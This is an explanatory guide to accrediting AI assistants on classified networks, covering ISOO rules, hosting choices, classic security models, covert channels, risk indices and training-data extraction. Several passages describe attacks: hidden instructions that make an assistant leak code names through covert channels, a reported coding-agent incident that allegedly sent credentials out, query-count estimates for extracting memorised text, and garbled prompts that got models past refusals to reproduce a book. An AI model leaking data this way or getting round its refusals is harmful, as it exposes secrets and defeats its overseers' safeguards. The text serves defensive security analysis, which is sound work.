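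Customers with highly confidential data can apply to have the storage and the human review switched off. Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately, and automated review may continue. An approved customer can confirm that storage is off by checking for a setting called ContentLogging, which appears with the value "false" only in that case. The accreditor should ask for a printout of this setting. It is the vendor's own statement, but it is specific enough that it could be proved wrong. The documentation describes the commercial service, so an agency that rents a classified region needs the same answers in writing for that region.

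### ISOO's ban and its three kinds of AI system

ISOO Notice 2026-01, published on March 30, 2026, is the most direct federal rule on putting secrets into AI. Whether it bans entering classified information or CUI into a system depends entirely on the system's connections. The ban covers systems connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or "otherwise connected" to environments without the proper accreditation.

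On a strict reading, this keeps CUI out of every assistant in a commercial cloud, whatever its impact level, because a company controls the machines. The word "otherwise" allows a looser reading, in which the internet and outside infrastructure are examples of unaccredited environments and a properly authorized cloud is acceptable. This fits what agencies do, since the Defense Department approves commercial clouds for CUI at levels 4 and 5. An official who relies on the looser reading should say so in the authorization, because an auditor could read the sentence strictly.

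ISOO also worded the ban for people who enter information. In the hypothetical deployment, a nightly job that copies new documents into the index moves far more text than the analysts type, so the agency should apply the ban to that job too.

Elsewhere in the notice, ISOO sorts AI systems into types to help officials discuss them. An open system adapts to the inputs it receives in use, like a chatbot that learns from its users. A closed system changes only when developers or administrators change it. A one-way system (ISOO's term is "asymmetric") takes in outside information, such as refreshed knowledge bases, but does not use or spread user input beyond the session or a "control boundary" that the administrator sets.

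The invented assistant partly fits all of these types. Its weights are frozen, as in a closed system, and its document collection grows, as in a one-way system. If the agency fine-tuned it every quarter on saved conversations, it would learn from its users, as an open system does. The one-way type can also miss leaks between compartments. If the administrator set the control boundary around the whole Secret network, an assistant that repeated one insider's question to all 1,800 outsiders would still count as one-way, because nothing had crossed the boundary.

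A more basic problem with the closed type is that one of ISOO's examples usually doesn't fit its description. ISOO lists deterministic behavior as a characteristic, meaning that "the output can largely be known in advance", and gives pre-trained models that receive no updates as an example, but such models usually vary their answers. Operators control this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so identical questions should get identical answers.

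Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for a small commercial model and about 9% for a small open model. Both models are old, but larger ones vary too. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, describes an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

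Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the same prompt can get different answers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The resulting tiny differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. One analyst's answer can therefore change because colleagues are busy, even though none of their text enters it.

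Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. *GYROval* estimates that repeatability reduces the server's throughput by roughly a third, and vendors that sell access over the internet do not guarantee it. An operator may not even be able to set the temperature of a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate work before it answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for such models, while DeepSeek's accepts it but ignores it.

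Determinism does not protect a secret, since a perfectly repeatable model that reveals a code name will reveal it every time. An accreditor who took ISOO's marks literally would have to refuse the label "closed" to nearly every language model in service, but that refusal would matter little. Repeatability matters for evidence, because a single clean test run of a variable model shows only what happened on that run. For containment, the accreditor learns more by asking whether anything analysts type ever reaches the weights, and where each outgoing connection leads.

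### Who hosts the model

Where the model runs determines much of the right-hand column of the earlier table, as well as how quickly the agency can get a better model or replace one that has a newly discovered weakness.

| Hosting | Who can touch the data besides the agency | How fast the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's commercial cloud | The vendor's administrators, and its misuse reviewers unless the agency opts out | As fast as the vendor releases models |
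| Government cloud region | Vendor staff who meet the government's screening rules | After the vendor installs the model there and officials accept it |
| Disconnected network run by a contractor | Cleared contractor staff | When someone brings in a checked copy |
| Agency's own hardware | Nobody, apart from repair staff | When the agency's engineers install it, if the developer will hand over the weights |

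In 2025, National Law Review described draft FedRAMP rules that would let cloud providers make significant changes without prior government approval. FedRAMP has since made notification the standard process, and it becomes mandatory for all Rev5 services on January 1, 2027. A provider could therefore replace a model soon after an agency finished testing it, which would invalidate the tests. An agency that rents a commercial service should get a contract term that keeps the current model version in place until the agency has repeated its tests on the new one.

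On a disconnected network, no vendor can change the model overnight, but a known weakness may stay in service for months, and the agency may have few models to choose from. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. When the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, in the dispute that a judge later decided against the Pentagon, the military faced losing a tool that many of its staff relied on. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by May 2026 eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy their models on the department's classified networks.

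If the invented agency runs the model on its own hardware, the fewest readers can see its secrets, and it can choose to accept the overhead of making answers repeatable. But it needs engineers who can run and patch a model server, and without them it may be safer in a government region at impact level 6. There, it should find out how many of the vendor's administrators can read memory or logs, and have each one either admitted to the compartment or technically locked out of it.

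### The coding agent on the Pentagon's network

In October 2026 WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor who helped administer a sensitive Pentagon system had allegedly connected it to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that secrets had allegedly left through that connection. The system holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), serves several intelligence agencies, and runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet under heavy security. Vittoria Elliott wrote the article from unnamed sources, and Constantin (2026) summarized it in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*.

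The contractor reportedly gave the agent a login with administrative rights to write code and set up cloud servers. The agent ran on the network for two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website that NIST has flagged as high risk. A flaw in that site could let attackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. Contractors must report such incidents within 72 hours, but WIRED's sources said that Accenture at first did not report this one to the government.

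Accenture denies the allegations. It told WIRED that a thorough and independent investigation had found them without merit, and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. The Defense Department declined to comment on its networks.

If the account is accurate, the contractor did almost exactly what ISOO bans, though ISOO addressed the ban to agency personnel. The CUI rules bind contractors through their contracts, and a September notice (ISOO, 2026) requires agencies to give each prime contractor specific guidance on safeguarding CUI and reporting its misuse. These documents make it possible to call the connection a violation and punish it, but they could not stop it. The login control checks whether a password is valid, and the contractor had handed over a valid one, so the system treated the agent as an administrator.

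A certificate for the vendor's cloud would not have filled the gap either. This kind of coding agent has a program on the user's computer and a model in the vendor's cloud, and FedRAMP excludes software that agencies install separately and run themselves. The agency is therefore responsible for finding and controlling the program.

The physical arrangement of the networks seems to have provided more protection than the paperwork. The reported account involves no classified systems, and a personal agent on a network with no route to the internet could not have reached its model. On NIPRNet, the equivalent protection would be a list of approved outside addresses, with everything else blocked, and administrative logins that need a physical card for each session. The invented agency's own assistant will also have tools and a login, so the agency's assessors should try to connect from the tool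 server to an address that is not on the list, and put the result in the file beside the description of the boundary.

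## Choosing the security model: one level for everyone, or several levels kept apart

Once an inventory shows where a system stores text, the accreditor must decide who may read it and how to label new text the system makes from several sources. A security model is a set of rules for these decisions, precise enough that engineers can prove properties of a system that follows them. Researchers wrote the main ones between 1973 and 1982, for computers shared by people with different clearances. An agency can avoid most of the difficulty by limiting a system to data that every user may read. Otherwise the system has to keep some users from reading some of the data, which is much harder when a language model writes the answers.

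### No reading up, no writing down

In all of these models, a label has a level (such as Secret) and a set of compartments, which may be empty. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's set. If the invented agency's compartment is K, an insider's label (Secret with K) dominates an outsider's (Secret with no compartments). Neither Top Secret without K nor Secret with K dominates the other, so labels can't all be ranked in a single order.

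David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research company, wrote the best-known model in the 1970s. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated it in simpler notation. It has two rules:

- No reading up (the "simple security property"): a user may observe an object, such as a file, only if the user's clearance dominates the object's label.
- No writing down (the "\*-property", pronounced "star-property"): a user may alter an object only if the object's label dominates the level at which the user is currently working.

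In symbols, for a user $u$ and an object $n$:

$$u \text{ observes } n \Rightarrow \text{clearance}(u) \ge \text{label}(n)$$

$$u \text{ alters } n \Rightarrow \text{label}(n) \ge \text{current level}(u)$$

The \*-property also forbids reading above the current level, which users can set anywhere up to their clearance. An officer with a Secret clearance can therefore log in at the unclassified level and write an unclassified memo, but can't open Secret files during that session.

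Bell and LaPadula meant the \*-property, the rule against writing information to a lower classification level, to guard against a cleared officer's programs. The officer could be trusted not to paste secrets into a memo, but a malicious program runs with the rights of whoever starts it and could quietly copy a Secret file into an unclassified one. An assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in a captured email poses the same risk, because it works with an insider's rights and the instruction may come from someone with no clearance. The \*-property would stop it from saving compartment text in a folder that outsiders can read, however well the attacker had phrased the instruction.

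### The label of a mixture

Bell and LaPadula's rules protect containers. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, dealt with what happens when a program mixes the contents of several. Denning defined an operation called the join, written ⊕, which gives the lowest label that dominates both of its inputs. In practice this is the higher of the two levels with the compartments of both. The join of Top Secret without K and Secret with K is Top Secret with K. For a result that a program computes from $n$ inputs,

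$$\text{label}(f(a_1, \ldots, a_n)) = \text{label}(a_1) \oplus \cdots \oplus \text{label}(a_n)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $f$, so the result gets the same label whether the program adds the inputs, translates them, summarizes them, or ignores half of them. Denning showed that the labels then form a lattice, a structure in which every set of labels has exactly one lowest label at or above them all, so software can compute the label of any mixture without human judgment. Most of the assumptions behind this follow from consistency. For instance, if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, banning flows from A to C would achieve nothing, because a program could send the information through B.

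The high-water mark applies the same rule, and it sets only a minimum classification. Officials may classify a compilation of ten unclassified documents even though the join of their labels is unclassified, and they can't determine from the labels alone when they should.

Denning also described implicit flows, which leak information without copying it. Suppose $b$ starts at 1 and a program runs the line "if $a = 0$ then set $b$ to 0". Anyone who reads $b$ afterwards learns whether $a$ was 0, even if the program skipped the assignment. An assistant creates an implicit flow if it tells an outsider "I can't discuss that project" about a real compartment project and "I know of no such project" about an invented one. The outsider receives no compartment text but can find out which projects exist by trying a list of guesses.

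### Trustworthiness turned upside down

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed Bell and LaPadula's rules to protect information against corruption. Biba's labels rate how trustworthy information is. In the strict version, a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself (no reading down) or alter anything more trustworthy (no writing up). These labels need to be separate from secrecy labels because, for example, many people with low clearances may read a database of supply routes, but very few should be able to change it.

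Language models rate very differently on confidentiality and integrity. A model trained only on public web pages contains no government secrets, so an agency can copy its weights onto any network. But anyone could have written those pages, so the weights get the lowest integrity label. Under Biba's strict rules, no trustworthy process could read the model's output, and the model could never update an important record. Almost nobody will accept that, so in practice a person or a separate program has to check the output first. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent design that automates such checks, but the agent completes considerably fewer tasks.

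### Covert channels and noninterference

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on private data so that it can pass the data only to its caller. Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. In a storage channel, the program writes the data somewhere an accomplice can read it. A legitimate channel is one the program is supposed to use, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode a secret. A covert channel is a path not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on the system's load. The program can send a 1 by keeping the processor busy for a second and a 0 by leaving it idle, while the accomplice times how long their own work takes. Lampson warned that the owner of the data will generally see no sign of the leak.

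The invented deployment has all three kinds of channel. The assistant could write compartment text to a shared conversation memory, which is a storage channel. Its answers are a legitimate channel, and a hidden instruction could make the model spell out a code name in the first letters of its sentences. If it saves answers for reuse, an outsider who gets an unusually fast answer may infer that someone recently asked the same question, which is a covert channel.

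Bell and LaPadula's rules don't deal with covert channels, because the rules track only who observes and alters which object. Denning explicitly left covert channels out. They are hard to design away because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working as it should. Covert channels matter when an honest user runs a hostile program, since a disloyal insider can simply read the secret and remember it.

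Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's noninterference, published in 1982, covers many of these leaks by ignoring the machinery inside the system and comparing what people put in with what others get out. Rushby's notation is convenient for stating it. The system starts in state $s_0$ and receives a sequence $\alpha$ of actions, each consisting of a user and a command. Let $\text{next}^*(s_0, \alpha)$ be the state it reaches, and $\text{out}(s, v, c)$ the output that user $v$ gets from command $c$ in state $s$. Let $\text{purge}_v(\alpha)$ be the same sequence after deleting every action by users whose clearance $v$'s clearance does not dominate. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every $\alpha$, $v$ and $c$,

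$$\text{out}(\text{next}^*(s_0, \alpha), v, c) = \text{out}(\text{next}^*(s_0, \text{purge}_v(\alpha)), v, c)$$

In words, an outsider sees exactly what they would have seen if the insiders had never used the system. A language model's answers vary at random, so the two sides of the equation should be the probabilities of each possible answer.

Noninterference is a demanding standard that exposes faults an access list would miss. Suppose the search software finds the ten passages closest to an outsider's question, then discards three because they belong to compartment K. The outsider gets an answer based on seven passages, but it would have drawn on ten if the insiders had never added their documents, so noninterference fails. An outsider who can count the cited sources learns that the compartment holds something relevant. The software should remove forbidden passages before it ranks the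 rest.

Ordinary model servers also fail the test for a subtler reason. Thinking Machines Lab found that the number of requests a server processes together can change the wording of an answer, so heavy use by insiders can alter what an outsider reads. Sending a message this way would be very hard. An authorizing official could reasonably accept that risk but should record it in the file.

### Why every model needs someone who may break it

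Taken strictly, these confidentiality rules let information move only toward stricter labels. A summary of compartment documents would have to stay in the compartment even after newspapers had published every fact in it. Noninterference would forbid warning allies based on a secret source, because what the allies read would depend on what insiders had done. Agencies issue warnings, answer Congress and declassify old files, so every working system has exceptions.

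Bell and LaPadula's model divides users and programs into trusted and untrusted ones. The \*-property, which forbids writing information down to a lower level, applies only to the untrusted. A trusted program may write down because someone has judged that it puts information only in suitably labeled places. The model doesn't explain how to make that judgment.

McLean (1987) showed why controlling such exceptions matters, using an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a user asks for a file, System Z lowers every label to the lowest level and grants the request. Every state it passes through obeys both of Bell and LaPadula's rules, yet any user can read any file. Some defenders of the model dismissed the example, while others argued that the model implicitly rules out changing labels. McLean answered that it contains no such ban, and that a model with one would be too restrictive to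 use. So an accreditor who has confirmed that a system follows Bell and LaPadula's rules still has to find out who or what can lower a label.

A language model is a poor candidate for that privilege. According to the US DoD Computer Security Center's *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985), the security core of a highly trusted system must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyze and test. A model with billions of weights is too large to meet the last requirement. It may flag a paragraph as fit for release, but a person, or a program simple enough to test thoroughly, should make the decision.

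### The label of an answer

Since any part of the context can influence any part of the answer, Denning's rule gives

$$\text{label(answer)} = \text{label(weights)} \oplus \text{label(instructions)} \oplus \text{label(question)} \oplus \text{label(passages)} \oplus \text{label(history)} \oplus \text{label(tool results)}$$

One compartment passage among 20 puts the whole answer in the compartment, including a sentence that came from one of the other 19.

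As calculated earlier, an assistant that draws ten documents at random from the invented collection has an 18% chance of drawing at least one from the compartment. For $n$ documents the chance is $1 - 0.98^n$, which rises quickly as $n$ grows.

| Documents read | Answers that carry the compartment label |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 (five questions in one conversation, ten documents each) | 64% |
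| 200 (an agent's research task) | 98% |

This is label creep. Labels can only go up, so the more a system reads, the more of its work ends up under the strictest label. If the collection held a second compartment of the same size, an agent that read 200 random documents would read something from both about 96% of the time. Only someone who belonged to both compartments could read its report, and there might be no such person.

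Real retrieval depends on the question, and documents from one compartment tend to concern the same places, people and equipment, so their passages tend to be retrieved together. Suppose 4% of questions concern subjects close to the compartment's, half of the passages retrieved for those questions come from K, and all other questions retrieve none from K. The average passage still has a 2% chance of coming from K, but only about 4% of 20-document answers carry the label, far below the 33% that the random formula gave.

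A working retrieval filter keeps compartment passages out of outsiders' answers, so label creep mainly affects the 200 insiders. If they ask 2,000 questions a day and half of the answers draw on K, the assistant writes 1,000 compartment answers a day. An insider must have an answer reviewed before sharing it with an outsider. If insiders want to share a tenth of them, reviewers must read 100 texts a day, many of which will contain nothing from the compartment. Bell and LaPadula's current level would reduce this work somewhat, because an insider could choose to work at plain Secret for an ordinary question, and the filter would then treat them as an outsider for that session.

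Users will complain that the join is far too cautious, and they will usually be right about the particular answer. An answer to "what time zone is the port in?" hardly depends on a compartment passage that the search happened to return, but there is no reliable way to prove that. Denning proposed checking programs before they run by tracing which variables feed which others. That works for payroll software, where most variables are unrelated. In a language model, every token in the context feeds the calculation for every later one, so the trace would give the same result as the join. Measuring how much a passage affected an answer might show a small effect, but a small effect can be enough to reveal one yes-or-no fact.

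Asking the model to label its own paragraphs doesn't solve the problem either. Decades before language models, the DoD Computer Security Center wrote that if a system is trusted only to run at a single level for everyone, its labels "cannot be assumed to accurately reflect data sensitivity". A model's guess at a label can still help a reviewer decide what to look at first.

### The label of the weights

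Training is also a computation with many inputs, so fine-tuned weights take the join of the labels on every document used for training. If the agency fine-tuned its model on all 100,000 documents, the weights would be Secret with K, and so would every answer, including one about lunch hours. Only 200 of the 2,000 analysts could then use the assistant, because of 2% of the training text.

The join does not depend on how much the model retains. If somebody overlooks one compartment document among the 98,000 others, the weights get the same label as if the model had trained on all 2,000. This strict rule is the right starting point, even though a model may retain nothing recognizable from a document it saw once, because the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants the lower label. Someone could argue for a deliberate exception, supported by test results. The official who grants one is declassifying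 the weights and should sign for that as a separate decision.

### Modes of operation

Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* describes how early computers sat in locked rooms that only authorized, trained staff could enter. Once computers had many users at once, the Defense Department sorted systems into modes by how much the machine had to do to keep people and data apart. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985) defines these modes.

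| Mode | Who uses the system | What the machine must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | People with clearance and need-to-know for everything on it | Nothing, as far as secrecy goes |
| System-high | People with clearance and authorization for everything on it, though not everyone needs all of it | Need-to-know |
| Compartmented | People with at least Top Secret clearance, some of whom lack some compartments | The walls between compartments |
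| Multilevel | People who lack clearance for some of the levels on it | The walls between levels |

The invented assistant is in substance multilevel, because some users may not see some of the data and only the system keeps that data from them. It doesn't fit the narrow definition of multilevel, though, which covers systems with more than one level, and this system has only one. It isn't system-high either. Although it runs on a Secret network and all 2,000 analysts hold Secret clearances, system-high also requires every user to hold every authorization, and 1,800 analysts lack the one for K. Nor is it compartmented in the 1985 sense, because its users don't have Top Secret clearances.

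The drawback of system-high mode is that every output must carry the strictest label on the system, with all its compartments, until an authorized person has reviewed it by hand. An assistant that wrote 20,000 answers a day would produce 20,000 documents under that label. This matters little when the system holds only plain Secret material and all the readers hold Secret clearances, but it is a severe problem if analysts mainly want help with unclassified reports.

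### Computing the risk index

The 1985 guidance turned the choice of mode into a subtraction. The risk index is the gap between the sensitivity of the most sensitive data on a system and the clearance of its least cleared user:

$$\text{risk index} = R_{\max} - R_{\min}$$

When the user's rating is at least as high as the data's, the index is 1 if the system holds a compartment that some users are not cleared for, and 0 otherwise. One table rates users 0 for no clearance, 2 for Confidential and 3 for Secret. The other rates data 3 for plain Secret, 4 for Secret with one compartment that some users are not cleared for, 5 for Secret with two or more such compartments, and 6 for Top Secret with one.

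The least cleared analysts in the invented agency rate 3, and the compartment documents rate 4, so the index is 1. A third table gives the minimum class of computer for each index, on a scale that the Defense Department used to grade computer systems. The classes relevant here are:

- C2: individual accounts, permissions that decide who may open what, and an audit trail.
- B1: everything in C2, plus labels that the system attaches to data and enforces whatever the users want.
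- B2: a formal security model behind the design, and measures against covert channels.
- B3: a security core small enough to analyze and test.
- A1: mathematical verification of the design.

Small changes to the deployment move it a long way up this scale.

| Version of the deployment | Data rating | User rating | Risk index | Minimum class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the compartment documents | 3 | 3 | 0 | C2 |
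| As proposed | 4 | 3 | 1 | B1 |
| With a second compartment | 5 | 3 | 2 | B2 |
| As proposed, but K is Top Secret | 6 | 3 | 3 | B3 |
| As proposed, but unreviewed answers reach people with no clearance | 4 | 0 | 4 | A1 |

The last row comes from a sensible rule about indirect users, which counts anyone who receives output that nobody has reliably reviewed, even if that person has never logged in. If an analyst asks for a harmless summary and emails it, unreviewed, to a harbor official without a clearance, the official becomes a user and the index rises from 1 to 4. The rule also counts people whose input nobody has reviewed for classification. On a literal reading, this includes the stranger who wrote a captured email, unless somebody checked the email's classification before it was indexed.

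The guidance's minimum classes for indices 3 and 4 are for an open environment, where the application software can't be presumed free of malicious logic. The guidance allows a lower class (B2 instead of B3 at index 3) in a closed environment, where developers hold sufficient clearances and there are controls against tampering with the software. A commercial language model can hardly meet these conditions, because most of its developers lack clearances and its training text comes from millions of strangers. An accreditor should therefore use the open-environment classes for any system built around one.

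The index is the same for one compartment document as for 2,000, though the guidance recommends considering a higher class if there is a great deal of highly sensitive data or many users have the lowest clearance. Both are true of the invented agency to some degree, as 90% of its analysts are outsiders. The grading scale is also obsolete. The international Common Criteria replaced it around the turn of the century, and nobody can buy a "B1" assistant today. The calculation is still useful for deciding what the machine must do by itself. An index of 0 means that the agency can rely on people's clearances, with software protecting only need-to-know. An index of 1 means that the software has to enforce labels, and the accreditor needs evidence that it does.

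### The record of multilevel systems

The theory was sound enough that governments and companies built systems on it, but the results were mostly discouraging. Honeywell's SCOMP reached class A1, but such systems sold in small numbers. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing a secure system for its VAX computers, aiming for A1, then canceled it in 1990 before release for lack of customers. High assurance took years of specification, documentation and testing, during which ordinary computers became faster and cheaper. Buyers ended up with slow machines that ran little of the software they wanted.

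The DoD Computer Security Center judged that in an open environment a risk index of 5 or more was beyond the technology of 1985, which ruled out letting uncleared users onto a machine with Top Secret data. Covert channels remained a problem even in systems that satisfied the formal rules, because closing them often slowed the machine down. Label creep also frustrated users, because files drifted up to levels where the people who needed them could no longer open them.

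American agencies mostly settled on separate networks, one for Secret and another for Top Secret compartmented material, with devices called guards to pass selected data between them. This is clumsy, because analysts work at two or three terminals and retype things. But an accreditor can check that no cable connects two networks far more easily than they can check a million lines of label-handling code.

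AI has revived interest in the multilevel approach because a model is more useful the more it can read. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force is making automated multilevel security a priority in its AI strategy. The article also advertises a conference panel on the subject and gives no results from a working system. It repeats the argument from the Federal News Network commentary that dividing data into separate bins can lose context or make operations more complex. These drawbacks are real, but they have to be weighed against the history of multilevel systems, which arrived late, cost a great deal and found few buyers.

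### Three designs for the invented agency

The agency could run a single system-high assistant for everyone, but it would have to either remove the 2,000 compartment documents or admit all 2,000 analysts to K. Admitting everyone would multiply the compartment's readership by ten and defeat its purpose. Removing the documents would give an index of 0 and make accreditation comparatively easy, but the insiders would lose help with the documents that are hardest to search by hand, because they can't ask most colleagues about them.

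A separate installation for each label keeps all the documents in use. One assistant would serve all 2,000 analysts from 98,000 documents. Another, with its own servers, document index, caches and logs, would serve the 200 insiders from all 100,000. Both systems have a risk index of 0, provided that the administrators of the insiders' system also belong to K. Plain Secret documents may be copied into the insiders' document index because information is allowed to flow toward a stricter label. An insider with an ordinary question can use the general assistant and get an answer without the compartment label.

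Separating levels used to mean buying another mainframe and maintaining a second set of everything. Language models have made part of this cheaper, because the agency can copy the weights and run them at any level if they contain no secrets. The insiders' 2,000 questions a day come to about one every 14 seconds over eight hours, so a server of their own would be lightly loaded. If even one more server is too expensive, the 1985 documents mention an older method called periods processing, in which one machine handles different levels at different times and operators clear it in between. This works well with frozen weights, because restarting the machine and loading a fresh copy of the file returns the model to its original state. The index, logs and saved conversations would still need separate storage.

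Separation scales badly as compartments are added. Five compartments allow 32 combinations of membership, and an analyst who belongs to three needs an assistant that can read all three. The agency would only have to build assistants for the combinations people hold, but in an intelligence agency that could be dozens.

The remaining design, which the agency has proposed, is one shared system with labels enforced outside the model. Software around the model gives each session a label, retrieves only what that label dominates, and applies the label to all output. The model itself is an untrusted program that processes one session at a time. Multilevel systems of the 1980s treated word processors the same way, running an untrusted copy at whatever level the user had chosen. The model's inability to track labels matters less in this design because the surrounding software tracks them. Metere (2026),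 in *enclawed*, built a similar host around an AI assistant, using Bell and LaPadula's rules, and warned that it is not an accredited certification. It also assumes a single user with the highest clearance on the system, so it does not test the separation between users that the agency needs.

Stamping each answer with the session's label is stricter than using the join, because an insider's answer carries K even if no compartment passage entered the context. It is also much simpler to check, because the accreditor has to establish that the software chose the right label at login, kept each session's data apart, and applied the stamp. For the exact join, the accreditor would also have to trust a record of every passage, memory and tool result that reached the model.

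For an agency with one compartment and 200 insiders, the separate installation is the better choice. It requires a server and some administration, but it prevents a mistake in the label-handling software from showing compartment text to the 1,800 outsiders. The shared design becomes reasonable when there are too many combinations of compartments to give each its own installation, or when insiders need to work with outsiders in the same tool all day. An official who approves the shared design accepts a risk index of 1 and should be able to name the few components that enforce the labels, and should not approve it if the language model is one of them.

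## Deciding whether secrets may be trained into the model

A shared assistant is much easier to defend if its weights contain no secrets, because the software around the model can then control all access to secrets. Agencies will still be tempted to fine-tune on their own documents, which has benefits. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, argues that fine-tuning embeds an organization's specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval does, and makes each answer cheaper by shortening the context. A model tuned on the invented agency's files might understand ship nicknames and office abbreviations that no public text explains. The accreditor has to work out how much of those files the model's users could extract.

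### How training text gets into the weights

Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the model's weights. For each correction, the training software has the model assign a probability to every possible next token in a passage, then changes the weights slightly so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Most corrections strengthen patterns that many passages share, such as grammar or the usual layout of a cable. A radar's serial number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it only if the weights store something specific to that passage. If enough corrections raise the probability of the same tokens, each becomes highly probable after the ones before it, and the model will write out the passage when someone supplies the beginning.

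Researchers found what makes memorization more likely several years ago, on models that are now obsolete. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarizes this work. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training text, some of it sensitive, from a language model. They later found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prefix the tester supplies. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models.

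Training methods have improved since then, but not enough to end the problem. *VaultGemma* (2025), a report from Google Research and Google DeepMind, compared successive versions of Google's open Gemma models and found less memorization in the newer ones, but a detectable amount in every version trained in the normal way.

An agency chooses the model's size and largely determines how often the model trains on each document. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small collection, so the model may train three or more times on a document that the agency holds only once.

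### From a prefix to a number of queries

To measure extraction, testers split a training passage $z$ into a prefix (its first $a$ tokens) and a target suffix (the next $k$ tokens). They give the model the prefix and check whether it writes the suffix. The usual test uses 50 tokens for each (somewhat under 40 words) and has the model always choose the most probable next token.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) showed that the usual test, which always takes the model's top-ranked token, misses passages that a persistent user could extract. In the paper's example, an open model matched the first 36 tokens of the target suffix but ranked the correct next token second, so it would have passed the test. With ordinary random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of writing the whole suffix.

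A better measure is therefore $p_z$, the probability that one random sample reproduces the suffix exactly. It is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+k} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

A tester who has the weights can compute $p_z$, the product of the token probabilities, in one pass without generating any text. The product shrinks quickly with length. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 87%, $p_z$ is about 0.1%.

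That sounds safe, but an attacker can ask more than once. One sample misses with probability $1 - p_z$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1 - p_z)^n$. The attacker therefore has at least a chance $c$ of success when $1 - (1 - p_z)^n \ge c$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1 - c)}{\log(1 - p_z)}$$

For $p_z$ = 0.1% and $c$ = 50%, the right-hand side is 692.8, so an even chance takes 693 queries.

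| $p_z$ | Queries for a 50% chance | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 693,000 | About 3 million |

Hayes and colleagues set no safe threshold because the tolerable risk depends on the information, but they suggest limiting queries to fewer than an attacker would need. In the invented agency, an outsider who typed ten questions a day would need 70 working days for an even chance at a passage with a $p_z$ of 0.1%. A script could send those 700 questions in an afternoon, so a daily limit is worth having. The limit protects a particular passage much better than the whole compartment. An attacker who had prefixes for 2,000 such passages and tried each one once would recover at least one with probability $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%.

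The attacker must also recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. Someone looking for phone numbers can dial them, but an outsider usually can't check the location of a radar. To test how well software can pick the right answer, Al Sahili and colleagues took 1,000 passages that each occur only once in a small open model's training data, generated 20 candidate suffixes per passage, and ranked the candidates. Ranking by the model's probabilities picked the exact suffix about half the time at best, and more elaborate rankings added little. The passages came from a benchmark built for extraction contests, so the success rate for ordinary documents is probably much lower. Still, the result shows that a model can reproduce text that appears only once in its training data.

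### What recent tests recovered

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, with the vendors' safeguards switched on. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply roughly matched, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction, with odd capitals and digits in place of letters, until one got through. They counted only long, nearly exact stretches of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs went like this:

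| Model | Garbled attempts before one worked | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

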